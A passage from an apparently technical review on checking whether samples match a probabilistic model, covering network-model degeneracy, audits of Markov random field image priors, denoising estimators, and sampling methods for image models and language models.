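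This preserves contrast, as Everink intended, but the samples also have winding borders. He shows that in a simplified version of the model these borders become fractals of dimension 1.25 as the grid gets finer, whereas a smooth curve has dimension 1. The samples showed in advance what kind of error to expect in his reconstructions, which had the same roughness. When he used the prior to sharpen a blurred image with straight edges, individual reconstructions had jagged edges. Averaging many reconstructions could remove the jaggedness, leaving greater uncertainty around the edges. He also removed the central 64 by 64 pixels from a 128 by 128 image. With no data in the gap, the prior joined the regions on either side along a winding border.

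### Networks that are almost empty or almost complete

Sociologists use distributions of the same form to model friendships, with possible links in place of pixels. An exponential random graph model gives a network a probability proportional to exp(θ₁ × first count + θ₂ × second count + ...), where the counts are of features such as links, triangles, or pairs of links that share a person. In a chapter of the National Research Council's *Dynamic Social Network Modeling and Analysis* (2003), the statistician Mark Handcock traces these models to Besag's work on spatial data.

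When researchers tried to simulate such networks, their samplers produced networks with no links or with every possible link, or made small changes for a long time and then jumped to a very different network. Handcock shows that these problems come from the form of the model as well as from the samplers. He calls a model degenerate if it places almost all its probability on a few networks, often the empty network, the complete network or both.

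For example, suppose a network has 100 people, each link contributes −4 to the exponent, and each pair of links sharing a person contributes 4/98, or about 0.0408. A new link between two people forms such a pair with every link that either of them already has. If a fraction d of all possible links exist, the two people have about 196d other links between them, so the log-odds of a link are about −4 + 8d. When 2% of possible links exist, the log-odds are −3.8 and each link has about a 2% chance of existing, so the network stays nearly empty. When 98% exist, the log-odds are +3.8 and the network stays nearly complete. At 50% the odds are even, but a small surplus of links makes further links more likely and a small shortage makes them less likely, so the network drifts to one extreme or the other.

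With these values the two extremes are equally probable. Lowering the −4 by about 0.0005 makes the nearly empty networks nine times as probable as the nearly complete ones. Suppose that the real network has 10% of its possible links, and that the modeller keeps the 4/98 and adjusts only the link parameter until the simulated average is right. If 90% of the samples have almost no links and 10% have almost all of them, the average density is

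0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%.

The average is right, but no sample has a density anywhere near 10%. The Ising model above its transition behaves the same way. Over many samples, each pixel is black half the time, but every large sample is mostly one colour. Maximum-likelihood fitting, like the maximum-entropy fitting of image priors, matches expected counts to observed ones, but it doesn't require any single sample to have the expected count.

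Fitting the second parameter too would rule out this mixture. If everyone in the real network has about ten links, there are about 4,400 pairs of links that share a person, whereas the mixture averages about 48,500. But that would not make the model a good one. In *Assessing Degeneracy in Statistical Models of Social Networks*, a working paper from the same year, Handcock mapped how often different parameter values produce reasonable networks. Slides from a course at SISMID (2025), a summer institute on infectious disease modelling, reproduce his map for a model with these two counts. Reasonable networks are likely only where both parameters are close to zero, where there is hardly any structure to study.

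Hunter, Goodreau and Handcock (2008), in *Goodness of Fit of Social Network Models*, made simulation a regular test of fitted models. They explain that a maximum-likelihood fit can still fail because, although it makes the observed network as probable as the model allows, quite different networks may be far more probable. They call a model degenerate if its simulated networks fail to reproduce an observed count that is in the model, and poorly fitted if the count is not in the model.

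Their main example is a school with 205 pupils and 203 mutual friendships. They simulated 100 networks from each fitted model and compared three features with the real school: how many friends each pupil has, how many friends two friends have in common, and how many steps separate any two pupils. A model fitted only to the number of friendships matched the first feature fairly well and the second badly. In the school, two friends have up to five friends in common. In the model, each friendship exists with probability 0.0097, independently of the others, so only about one pair of friends in fifty would have any friend in common. Adding terms for grade, race and sex brought the distances between pupils much closer to the real ones, but still produced far too few common friends.

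Rewarding triangles to fix this can produce the same runaway growth as in the example of 100 people. *New Specifications*, by Snijders, Pattison and colleagues, had proposed counts designed to avoid that growth, and Hunter and colleagues used a version of them. At the setting they chose, the first friend that two friends have in common counts as 1, the second adds 0.22, and the third adds 0.05. The total for one friendship stays below 1.29 however many friends the two share, which limits how much each new link can raise the probability of others. Terms of this kind improved the fit dramatically.

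The choice of terms still mattered. When Hunter and colleagues added only a term for the number of friends per pupil to the simplest model, it matched that feature better but seems to have matched the distances between pupils less well. They suggest that the term creates very popular pupils who make friends regardless of grade and so shorten the paths between grades, whereas real pupils mostly befriend others in their own grade. When fitted to the largest school in the study, with 2,209 pupils, their fullest model clearly failed to reproduce the distances between pupils. This was typical for the larger schools, but the model tended to fit the smaller ones well.

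## Why did image priors that worked well in practice generate the wrong statistics?

Hunter and colleagues made simulation a regular test of network models, but in image processing hardly anyone followed Zhu and Mumford's example for more than ten years. Partly because the available samplers were slow, researchers judged a prior by how well it removed noise or repaired scratches, and the priors did these tasks well. In 2010 Schmidt and colleagues sampled from several of the most successful priors and found that the samples had the wrong statistics, even for the features that the priors' own potentials act on.

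### The priors they tested

A pairwise MRF applies the same potential ψ to the difference d between each pair of adjacent pixels. Schmidt and colleagues tested two popular choices of ψ. One was the generalised Laplacian, which with their settings is ψ(d) = 0.5|d|^0.7 and rises steeply near zero, then more slowly. The other was ψ(d) = −log h(d), where h(d) is the share of adjacent pixel pairs in photographs that differ by d, so the more common a difference is in photographs, the lower its energy. Researchers liked both choices because exp(−ψ) has much the same shape as the histogram of differences in photographs.

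A Field of Experts acts on larger groups of pixels. Roth and Black (2005), in *Fields of Experts*, applied 24 filters to every block of 5 by 5 pixels. If J_i(x_k) is the value of filter i at block k, the energy of the image is

U(x) = Σ_k Σ_i α_i log(1 + ½ J_i(x_k)²).

Because of the logarithm, a filter value of 100 has only about twice the energy of a value of 10. Zhu and Mumford had picked their filters from a list, but Roth and Black learned both the filters and the weights α_i from photographs. They wanted a general-purpose prior that would "capture the statistics of natural scenes". On 68 test photographs, their prior removed noise nearly as well as the best specialised method of the time.

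Weiss and Freeman (2007), in *What makes a good model of natural images?*, learned such filters without sampling, by looking for ones that give small values on photographs and large values on most other images. This made learning much faster, but it also meant that nobody had to look at what the finished prior generated. Schmidt and colleagues tested one of Weiss and Freeman's priors, with filters of 15 by 15 pixels, and the prior from Roth and Black's journal article, also called *Fields of Experts* (2009).

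### What the samples contained

Schmidt and colleagues drew 3,000 images of 50 by 50 pixels from each prior. They used a faster sampler than Zhu and Mumford's and tested whether it had run long enough. Pixels at the edge of an image belong to fewer groups than pixels inside it and tend to take extreme values. To limit this effect, they fixed the outermost pixels at values from real photographs and collected statistics only from the central 32 by 32 pixels. They compared these statistics with those of 3,000 patches of the same size from photographs.

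The measure was the KL divergence between the two histograms of a feature. For a pairwise prior, the feature was the difference between adjacent pixels. For a Field of Experts, the features were the responses of the model's own filters, and the divergences were averaged across filters.

| Prior | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Two conventional pairwise priors | 1.37 and 1.57 |
| Relearned pairwise prior | 0.006 |
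| Roth and Black's Field of Experts | 2.19 |
| Weiss and Freeman's Field of Experts | 5.26 |
| Relearned Field of Experts | 0.08 |

*Filter-Based Probabilistic Markov Random Field Image Priors* (Gao, 2023), a thesis that retells the study, gives the formula as the sum of q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)), where q is the histogram of the samples and p is that of the photographs. The exponential of this sum is easier to interpret. For values drawn from the samples, it is the geometric mean of how many times more common each value is in the samples than in the photographs. This factor is 4 to 5 for the conventional pairwise priors, about 9 for Roth and Black's prior, about 190 for Weiss and Freeman's, and less than 1.01 for the relearned pairwise prior.

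All the older priors generated far too many filter values near zero. In the samples Gao prints from Weiss and Freeman's prior, the pixels of a single image span only about six grey levels, whereas an ordinary photograph can use 256. Schmidt and colleagues credit an earlier warning to a 2009 master's thesis by Levi, who sampled from Roth and Black's prior and found too few extreme filter values.

The result for the pairwise priors is surprising because, by the maximum-entropy argument of Zhu and colleagues, some potential makes a pairwise prior's samples match the histogram of differences exactly. Schmidt and colleagues therefore concluded that the shape of ψ had to be at fault.

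### Why copying the histogram fails

Copying the histogram into the potential is correct for a row of pixels, because the differences along the row are independent. It fails on a grid, even with two colours. If neighbours agree 90% of the time, copying that rate gives b = ln 9 = 2.20, as in the row, but neighbours in samples from the grid model then agree more than 99.9% of the time.

The excess comes from the influence of the surrounding pixels. Two adjacent pixels form one side of a square of four, and the other three sides make a detour from one to the other. The potentials along the detour also penalise a large difference between the two pixels, and so do those along many longer detours. Let r(d) be the total weight of all the ways to fill in the rest of the image when the two pixels differ by d. In the samples,

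share of pairs that differ by d ∝ exp(−ψ(d)) × r(d).

Since r(d) is largest near zero, copying the potential counts the preference for small differences twice, once in exp(−ψ) and again in r. The histogram of the samples is therefore too sharply peaked. For the samples to have histogram h, exp(−ψ(d)) must be proportional to h(d)/r(d), which falls off more slowly than h. But dividing by r once will not work, because r depends on ψ.

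If the histogram of differences in the photographs is Gaussian with variance V, the copied potential is ψ(d) = d²/(2V). An image of n pixels has nearly 2n adjacent pairs, but only n−1 of the differences can vary freely, because the differences around any closed loop must add up to zero. A quadratic energy averages ½ per free quantity, so the total energy is about n/2, or ¼ per pair. If d²/(2V) averages ¼, the variance of d in the samples is V/2, half what was intended. To get V in the samples, the modeller would have to use 2V in the potential.

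Real histograms are not bell-shaped, and no such formula gives the correction for them. One has to find the potential by sampling, as Zhu and Mumford did.

### Relearning the potentials

Schmidt and colleagues wrote exp(−ψ) as a weighted sum of 15 bell curves, from very narrow to very wide, and learned the weights from photographs. The learned pairwise potential rises more slowly for large differences than the copied one, as expected from the argument about r(d). Samples drawn using it have almost exactly the right histogram.

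They also learned a Field of Experts with eight filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Its potentials have a narrow dip at zero and are nearly flat elsewhere, so beyond a certain point the size of a filter value hardly matters. Roth and Black's logarithmic potentials, by contrast, keep rising too much for large values. Weiss and Freeman had fitted their potentials to histograms in advance, which Gao considers inappropriate for the same reasons as in pairwise priors.

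The researchers then measured features that no potential acts on. They applied random filters of 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 pixels and took differences between adjacent pixels after shrinking the images once or twice. In photographs, all these features have many extreme values. Samples from the relearned pairwise prior matched the photographs for the smallest filters and the unshrunken image, but their histograms approached a bell curve for larger filters and coarser scales. Gao later measured divergences for this prior of 0.16 for random filters and 0.21 for differences at several scales, roughly 25 to 35 times the divergence on the feature it was fitted to.

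If sharp jumps in brightness were scattered at random, we would expect a large filter's responses to follow a bell curve, because the filter adds up many pixels and isolated jumps average out. In a photograph, the border of an object can run across the filter and produce an extreme response. Gao describes samples from the relearned pairwise prior as locally uniform with isolated "speckles", the fault that Zhu and Mumford saw in their three-filter model. The relearned Field of Experts produced jumps that lay near one another. Its statistics came closer to those of photographs at larger scales, but still differed from them.

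Gao also refitted Zhu and Mumford's multi-scale model at three scales, using continuous grey levels and a faster sampler, and again found an inverted potential. Gao attributes the inversion to the need to counter the bell curve at coarser scales. The samples had large uniform areas and simple edges, but how one difference depends on the next still differed noticeably from what is found in photographs.

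### Missing brightness or incomplete learning?

The relearned Field of Experts was still more than ten times as far from its own target statistics as the relearned pairwise prior. Two groups explained the remaining faults of such models differently.

In *Generating more realistic images using gated MRF's*, Ranzato, Mnih and Hinton (2010) attributed the wrong statistics to the way the priors treated brightness. They call their models gated MRFs because hidden variables switch the interactions between pixels on and off. A Field of Experts with logarithmic potentials is one such model. Given the hidden variables, the image follows a Gaussian distribution. The hidden variables set how strongly pixels agree with one another, but the mean of the Gaussian is always zero.

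Ranzato and colleagues illustrate the problem with images of two pixels. If each image's average brightness is subtracted, smooth images lie close to the origin, and edges, where one pixel is bright and the other dark, lie along one diagonal. Two Gaussians centred on the origin can describe both groups. If the images keep their different brightnesses, the smooth ones spread out along the other diagonal and the edges scatter over the whole plane. Gaussians centred on the origin can still represent the agreement between the two pixels, but they will probably miss the edges. Ranzato and colleagues therefore added a second set of hidden variables that shift the mean.

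Ranzato and colleagues also changed how filters repeat across the image. In a Field of Experts, copies of the same filter overlap, so their values are strongly correlated, and they argue that this makes good filters hard to learn. They instead placed copies of the same filter side by side without overlapping.

They trained the models on photographs of about 160 by 160 pixels and drew samples of the same size. Then they compared the histograms of 24 filters in the samples with those in photographs and in random images. The table gives some of their results. They computed the KL divergence in the opposite order from Gao, so these values are not comparable with the earlier ones.

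| Model | Divergence from photographs | Divergence from random images |
|---|---|---|
| Without brightness variables, overlapping filters | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Without brightness variables, tiled filters | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| With brightness variables (mPoT) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| With brightness variables (mcRBM) | 1.5 less 0.5, or 1.0 | 1.5 |

| With brightness variables (mHPoT) | 0.8 | 1.7 |

Samples from the models without brightness variables were closer to random images than to photographs, and adding the variables reversed this. Ranzato and colleagues take the reversal as evidence for all three extended models, but only mPoT came closer to photographs than the plain model with overlapping filters. The other two were further from photographs, at 0.8 and 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the plain model, and they show the reversal only because they were further still from random images. The pictures are better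 evidence for the brightness variables, since smooth regions, sharp boundaries and simple textures appeared only in samples from models with those variables.

Gao and Roth (2012), in *How well do filter-based MRFs model natural images?*, blamed the learning procedure. Roth and Black had used contrastive divergence, and so had Schmidt and colleagues. This method starts the sampler at real photographs, runs it for a few steps (often just one), and adjusts the parameters until the altered images have the same average statistics as the originals. It is fast because the sampler never has to converge, but it tests the model only on slightly altered photographs, so it can miss faults that appear after a long run.

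Gao and Roth switched to persistent contrastive divergence, in which the sampler continues from its previous images after each adjustment instead of returning to the photographs. Zhu and Mumford had done much the same in the 1990s. When Gao and Roth kept the 2010 filters and relearned only the potentials, the divergence fell below 0.01 for every filter with a reported value. With further changes, such as keeping each filter at a fixed overall size so that none shrank to zero, the mismatch on random filters, coarser scales and neighbouring differences fell about tenfold.

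This result is evidence against part of the other explanation, because Gao and Roth's model reproduces the statistics they measured even though its filters overlap and it has no brightness variables. But they worked with patches of 48 by 48 pixels, so their results do not show whether brightness variables help with structure across a larger picture.

### How the same priors could denoise well

The obvious objection to the audit is that the older priors had worked. To remove noise from a picture y, most researchers used the MAP estimate, the image x that minimises

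‖y − x‖² / (2σ²) + λU(x),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Bayes' rule sets the weight λ to 1. In practice, researchers tuned it for the best results, and Roth and Black chose an equivalent weight separately for each noise level.

Tuning the weight λ replaces the prior with a different one, proportional to exp(−λU(x)), whose samples have different statistics. If the potentials are too strong overall, a smaller weight compensates, and the error is not visible in the denoised picture. A weight that changes with the noise level does not correspond to a single prior, because the distribution of noise-free photographs does not depend on how noisy the camera is.

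Schmidt and colleagues compared this practice with the posterior mean, the average of all possible clean images weighted by their probability given the noisy one. They computed this mean by averaging many samples, with λ fixed at 1. The table shows results for ten photographs with noise of σ = 20. Scores are in decibels, and a gain of 3 halves the mean squared error. The noisy photographs score about 22.1.

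| Prior | MAP, λ = 1 | MAP, tuned λ | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, copied histogram | 23.96 | 26.92 | 24.72 |
| Pairwise, generalised Laplacian | 22.97 | 27.59 | 23.92 |
| Pairwise, relearned | 26.48 | 26.55 | 28.32 |
| Roth and Black's Field of Experts | 23.81 | 28.92 | 24.95 |
| Weiss and Freeman's Field of Experts | 20.45 | 28.47 | 21.47 |
| Field of Experts, relearned | 25.15 | 27.98 | 28.91 |

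The older priors depended heavily on the tuned weight. For Weiss and Freeman's prior, the weight improved the score by 8 decibels, a sixfold reduction in squared error. Without it, both of that prior's estimates were worse than the untouched noisy pictures. If a prior is correct, the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate, so on average it cannot be worse than the noisy picture. The posterior mean's score of 21.47 is therefore strong evidence, from the task itself, that this prior does not describe photographs.

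The relearned priors did best with the posterior mean and no tuning. At this noise level, the relearned Field of Experts only matched Roth and Black's tuned one, but at σ = 10 it scored 32.85 against 32.63. Schmidt and colleagues had tuned λ on the test photographs, which favours the tuned scores, and their prior had eight small filters against Roth and Black's 24 larger ones. On the set of 68 photographs, with σ = 25, the relearned prior scored 27.95, Roth and Black's scored 27.44, and a Field of Experts that other researchers had trained specifically for MAP denoising scored 27.86.

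### Why MAP estimates misrepresent the prior

Under MAP estimation with tuned weights, the relearned pairwise prior scored lower than both conventional priors, although its samples were far closer to photographs. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the lower score to MAP estimates not following the prior used to produce them, which *Model distortions in Bayesian MAP reconstruction* (Nikolova, 2007) had shown to be an inherent problem with MAP estimation.

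A single brightness difference is enough to see the effect. Suppose that true differences follow a Laplacian distribution, proportional to exp(−|d|/10), and that the noise has a standard deviation of 20. If we observe a difference y, the MAP estimate minimises

(y − d)²/(2 × 20²) + |d|/10.

The solution is exactly zero whenever y lies between −40 and 40, and otherwise it is y moved 40 towards zero. About 90% of observed differences fall within that range, so about 90% of the estimates are exactly zero, a value that has probability zero under the prior. Both the prior and the noise model are correct here, so the distortion comes entirely from choosing the most probable value.

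In a photograph, the result is flat patches separated by steps. Schmidt and colleagues compared the differences in ten denoised photographs with those in the clean originals and found a KL divergence of 1.64 for MAP and 0.03 for the posterior mean. A single random draw from the posterior would also have the right statistics on average if the prior were correct, but its expected squared error is twice that of the posterior mean. This helps explain why Levi got limited results when restoring images from single draws.

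Schmidt and colleagues tested how far denoising depends on the quality of the prior by varying the two parameters of the generalised Laplacian, ψ(d) = β|d|^γ. For each setting, they measured the KL divergence between samples and photographs, and the denoising score on one test image. Lower divergence tended to go with better denoising, but the correlation between divergence and score was weaker for MAP (−0.43) than for the posterior mean (−0.84). MAP did best with γ = 1, the Laplacian, even though other settings gave better samples.

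These correlations come from a single image of 128 by 128 pixels, one noise level and one family of pairwise priors, so the exact values may not carry over to other cases. The denoising table shows a similar pattern for a wider range of priors. It may also explain why better generative priors had not been widely adopted, since anyone who tried one with the usual MAP method would have seen it perform worse.

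### What a good denoising score certifies

A good denoising score under tuned MAP shows that an energy, a weight and an estimation method work well together at the noise levels tested. That may be enough for someone who only wants to denoise pictures at those levels. Roth and Black's tuned prior had the best score in its column, and its poor samples do not make its denoised pictures any worse. But Roth and Black also claimed that the prior captured the statistics of natural scenes, and the score is weak evidence for that.

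Denoising is also an easy test of a prior, because the noisy picture already contains the large structures and the average brightness of each region. The prior only has to remove fine variation, and Ranzato and colleagues point out that any penalty on such variation does this fairly well. They cite a finding from Roth and Black's journal article that randomly chosen parameters remove Gaussian noise almost as well as learned ones.

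Even the posterior mean improves only slightly when the prior improves a lot. Gao and Roth's tenfold reduction in mismatch raised the score on the 68 photographs from 27.95 to 28.18 for a model of the same design, a drop of about 5% in squared error. Their largest model reached 28.26, close to the 28.35 of BM3D, a leading specialised method. The scores alone would have given a researcher little reason to suspect that the earlier model's statistics were ten times further from those of photographs.

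Tests that fill in missing pixels can also miss wrong statistics, even though the prior has no data inside the gap. Roth and Black used their prior to remove text printed over a photograph and scored 29.06 decibels, against 27.56 for an earlier method. However, they again looked for a low-energy image, and multiplying the whole energy by a constant does not change which image has the lowest energy, so potentials that were far too strong would have given the same repair. The strokes of the text were also thin, so the surrounding pixels largely determined what belonged underneath.

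## How are samples drawn, and how can one tell that they come from the model?

The histograms that Schmidt and colleagues compared with photographs describe a prior only if the samples came from it. A sampler that stops too early can make a good prior look bad. Suppose the row of pixels has b = 3.89, so runs average 50 pixels under the prior, and a single-site Gibbs sampler starts from random noise, where runs average 2. After a few sweeps, the runs are still much too short.

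Stopping the sampler early can also make a bad prior look good. On a large grid with b = 1.00, samples from the Ising model are about 96% one colour. If the sampler starts from noise, black and white patches form first and widen roughly as the square root of the number of sweeps, until one colour takes over. A run stopped partway shows broad regions of both colours in about equal amounts. The prior for scanned drawings was meant to generate images like this, but it almost never does.

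### Redrawing the whole image at once

Schmidt and colleagues used a faster sampler that relies on each potential being a mixture of bell curves centred on zero. It attaches a hidden label to every filter value, recording which curve the value came from, and alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the image fixed and draw each label. A curve's probability is proportional to its weight times its height at the current filter value.
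2. Hold the labels fixed and draw a new image. Each filter value now has a single bell curve, so the image as a whole follows a Gaussian distribution.

For example, suppose the potential on differences between adjacent pixels mixes two equally weighted curves with standard deviations of 5 and 50. If two pixels differ by 2, the sampler labels them with the narrow curve with probability 90%, and the next image will probably keep them alike. If they differ by 30, the label is almost certainly the wide curve, and they can differ strongly again in the next image. The labels therefore mark where edges may occur, and the sampler redraws them in every round.

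The second step needs some linear algebra, because the covariance matrix of a whole image is too large to handle directly. Let F be the matrix that computes all the filter values from the image, and let D be a diagonal matrix containing one over the variance of each value's curve. The image then has covariance (FᵀDF)⁻¹, leaving aside a very weak penalty on large pixel values that keeps the distribution normalisable. To sample from it, one draws a vector y of independent standard Gaussian numbers and solves

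FᵀDF x = Fᵀ√D y.

The right-hand side has covariance FᵀDF, so the solution x has the required covariance. Each filter covers only a few pixels, so FᵀDF is mostly zeros and the equations are quick to solve.

Some of the older priors did not have potentials of this form, so Schmidt and colleagues fitted mixtures to them, with a KL divergence below 0.0005 for each potential. That error is far smaller than the mismatches they then found in the samples.

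### Following the gradient

In an energy-based model, a neural network computes the energy of the whole image, and no mixture of bell curves is available. Updating one pixel at a time is also too slow at ordinary image sizes, as Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, point out. Like others in this field, they use Langevin sampling, which moves all the pixels together:

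x_new = x − (ε²/2) ∇U(x) + ε z.

Here ∇U(x) is the gradient of the energy, ε sets the step size, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The gradient term lowers the energy, and the noise keeps the image from settling at the lowest point.

The balance between the gradient term and the noise determines the distribution. With a single variable and U(x) = x²/2, the correct distribution is a bell curve with variance 1. The update becomes x_new = (1 − ε²/2)x + εz, and the variance of x settles at 1/(1 − ε²/4). For ε = 0.1 this is 1.0025, but for ε = 1 it is 1.33. An extra step that accepts or rejects each move removes the error, though most researchers omit it when ε is small. Halving the noise without changing the gradient term would cut the variance to a quarter, giving the distribution at temperature ¼ instead of 1.

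Small steps are accurate but slow. At ε = 0.1, each step keeps 99.5% of the current value on average. A chain that starts 10 units from the centre is still about 6 units away after 100 steps, and takes about 900 to come within 0.1 units of it.

### Sampling with a denoiser

A network trained to remove noise has no explicit energy. Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, in *Stochastic Solutions for Linear Inverse Problems*, nevertheless sample from the prior implicit in one, using a classical result in statistics. Let y be a clean image plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and let p_σ(y) be the density of such noisy images. The denoiser with the lowest mean squared error returns the posterior mean x̂(y), and

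x̂(y) − y = σ² ∇ log p_σ(y).

This follows from writing p_σ(y) as the integral of p(x)g(y − x) over all clean images x, where g is the density of the noise. The gradient of g(y − x) with respect to y is g(y − x)(x − y)/σ², so σ²∇p_σ(y) is the integral of (x − y)p(x)g(y − x). Dividing by p_σ(y) turns this integral into the posterior average of x − y, which is x̂(y) − y.

For instance, if clean values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 20 and the noise has σ = 10, the best denoiser multiplies every value by 0.8. It changes 50 to 40, a correction of −10. The noisy values have variance 500, so the gradient at 50 is −50/500 = −0.1, and multiplying by σ² = 100 also gives −10.

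Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli start from pure noise and repeatedly move the image part of the way towards its denoised version, usually adding a smaller amount of fresh noise. They estimate how much noise remains from the size of the correction, and stop when little is left. They describe the result as a "high-probability" image near a local optimum of the prior, but don't claim that each image appears in proportion to its probability.

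In a simple case, the procedure nearly reproduces the prior's spread instead of piling samples up at the peak. If a single variable has a bell-curve prior with standard deviation 10, and the procedure uses a perfect denoiser, very small steps and no added noise, the variable shrinks in proportion to √(100 + σ²) as σ falls. Runs that start with a spread of 100 finish with a spread of 9.95.

The starting noise can still affect the samples. In a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, the average of independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.025, so every run starts with nearly the same overall brightness. Without added noise, an accurate denoiser would barely change that brightness, and the samples would vary too little in brightness whatever the prior. A trained network also only approximates the posterior mean, and its corrections need not be the gradient of any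 single distribution.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. One can therefore sample a text from left to right, as with the row of pixels, and get an exact, independent draw without running a chain.

This is true only if one draws each token with the model's own probabilities. Many programs change these probabilities. A temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Truncation discards unlikely tokens, for example by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%. The row with b = 2.20 shows how much these settings can matter.

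| Setting | Chance of repeating the last colour | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 90% | 10 pixels |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98.8% | 82 pixels |
| Temperature 1, top 90% only | 100% | The colour never changes |

An audit at either altered setting would measure the combined effect of the model and the setting. Truncation is especially misleading in an audit for rare outputs, because it may remove them.

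Lowering the temperature token by token also differs from lowering it for whole texts, as one does with a Gibbs distribution. Suppose a text starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with B 40% of the time, followed by a single ending. At temperature 0.5, token-by-token sampling chooses A 69% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts and rescaling would make A's share only 18%, because each text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06, compared with 0.4 for the text that starts with B.

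Blocking tokens to enforce a format causes a similar distortion. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B the other 10%. After A, it completes the text validly only 1% of the time, while after B it always does. Among the model's valid texts, 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or about 8%, start with A. But if a program blocks each invalid token as it comes up, 90% of the texts start with A.

Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, when they used a language model to write test files for the database program SQLite. Only 2 of 500 unrestricted outputs had valid syntax, so discarding the invalid ones wasted nearly all of the samples. Blocking invalid tokens made every output valid, but the KL divergence from the correct distribution did not fall as they drew more samples.

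### Samples reweighted by a score

The correct distribution over valid texts is an example of a reweighted model,

π(x) = P(x)φ(x) / Z,

where P is the language model and φ is a weight computed from the whole text. For valid syntax, φ is 1 or 0. It could also be the exponential of a score, or the probability that a classifier assigns to some property. One cannot sample this distribution directly from left to right, because the weight is known only at the end.

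The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm handles such cases with a chain. From the current text x, it proposes a new text y with probability q(y|x) and accepts it with probability

min{1, π(y)q(x|y) / (π(x)q(y|x))}.

If the sampler rejects y, it keeps x and counts x again. Z cancels in the ratio. The factors q correct for a proposal method that favours some texts over others.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose a new text by cutting the current one at a random point and regenerating the rest with invalid tokens blocked. In the example of A and B, suppose that the program always regenerates the whole text. It then proposes a text starting with A 90% of the time, but it accepts a change from B to A with a probability of only (0.009 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 1%, and it always accepts a change from A to B. In the long run, 8% of its texts start with A, which is the correct share.

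Cutting the text near the end makes only small changes, while starting over can lead to many rejections. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the chain converges if it always has some chance of regenerating the whole text. In their tests, its samples came closer to the correct distribution than samples from earlier methods did.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) instead uses methods that build many texts in parallel. The simplest, importance sampling, draws K complete texts from a proposal distribution q, weights each by P(x)φ(x)/q(x), and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. If the desired texts are rare, all K samples may be useless.

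Sequential Monte Carlo weighs the drafts while they are still incomplete. After each new token, it copies promising drafts and drops poor ones. To decide which are promising, Zhao and colleagues train a twist function, ψ, which estimates the average final weight φ if the language model completes the draft. Each draft's weight for one step is

[P(new token) / q(new token)] × [ψ(longer draft) / ψ(shorter draft)],

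with the true φ replacing ψ at the last token. In the example of A and B, the ideal twist is 0.01 after A and 1 after B. Of 100 drafts, about 90 start with A and have a total weight of 0.9, and about 10 start with B and have a total weight of 10. Resampling in proportion to weight gives A a share of 8% at the first token, before the program has spent any effort on the endings.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a small model that writes children's stories, with the aim of sampling stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Generating stories and discarding the unsuitable ones could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find one. Importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found none, while resampling with learned twists eventually came close to the target distribution. Also using the twists to choose the tokens gave the same accuracy with far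 fewer drafts.

### Bounding the normalising constant

Zhao and colleagues measure how close such samples are to the target by bounding log Z from both sides. The average weight of the drafts is an unbiased estimate of Z. Since the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, the expected log of this estimate is at most log Z. The upper bound requires one exact sample from the target. They run the procedure again, always keeping that sample among the drafts, and the expected log of the new estimate is at least log Z.

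If a model generates one of two texts, each with probability 0.5, and their weights are 1 and 3, then Z = 2 and log Z = 0.69. The expected log weight of a single draft from the model is 0.55, which is a lower bound on log Z. The target gives the second text a probability of 0.75, so the expected log weight of an exact sample from it is 0.82, which is an upper bound. The gap of 0.27 is the sum of the KL divergences between the model and the target in the two directions. With more drafts, the bounds get closer. The gap is still at least as large as the same sum computed between the distribution of the sampler's output and the target, so a small gap guarantees that the samples are nearly correct.

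The exact sample is essential, because a sampler that always misses the same rare texts can give a stable lower bound that is much too low. In some tasks an exact sample is easy to get. To test gap-filling, Zhao and colleagues generated 25 tokens, treated the last ten as given, and used the first 15 as an exact sample of what could come before them. With an arbitrary score, there may be no easy way to get an exact sample.

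They also used the bounds to check models trained directly towards a target distribution. For toxic stories, they compared their twist-guided sampler with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used to train language models. The divergence from the samples to the target was 0.98 for PPO and 1.11 for the twist-guided sampler. In the opposite direction, which is more sensitive to texts that the target includes but the sampler leaves out, it was 1.32 for PPO and 1.07 for the twist-guided sampler. A trained model's samples can therefore differ from the distribution it was trained to produce.

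### Chains from different starting points

Exact samples from image priors are usually unavailable. Schmidt and colleagues replaced Zhu and Mumford's single restart with a numerical test, the potential scale reduction factor of Gelman and Rubin. For each sample, they ran three chains, one starting from a photograph, one from a smoothed copy of it and one from a noisy copy. They recorded the energy at each iteration and discarded the first half of each chain.

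Let n be the number of values kept from each chain, W the average variance within the chains, and B the variance of the chain means multiplied by n. The factor is

R̂ = √(((n − 1)W + B) / (nW)).

If the chains no longer depend on their starting points, their means differ only by chance and R̂ is close to 1. The table gives an invented example.

| | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Values kept per chain, n | 100 | 1,000 |
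| Chain means | 10, 12, 14 | 11.9, 12.0, 12.1 |
| Variance within chains, W | 4 | 4 |
| n × variance of the means, B | 400 | 10 |
| R̂ | 1.41 | 1.001 |

In the short run, each chain looks stable on its own, and only comparing them shows that they disagree. Smoothed and noisy copies are sensible starting points for this test because the smoothed copy starts with low energy and the noisy copy with high energy.

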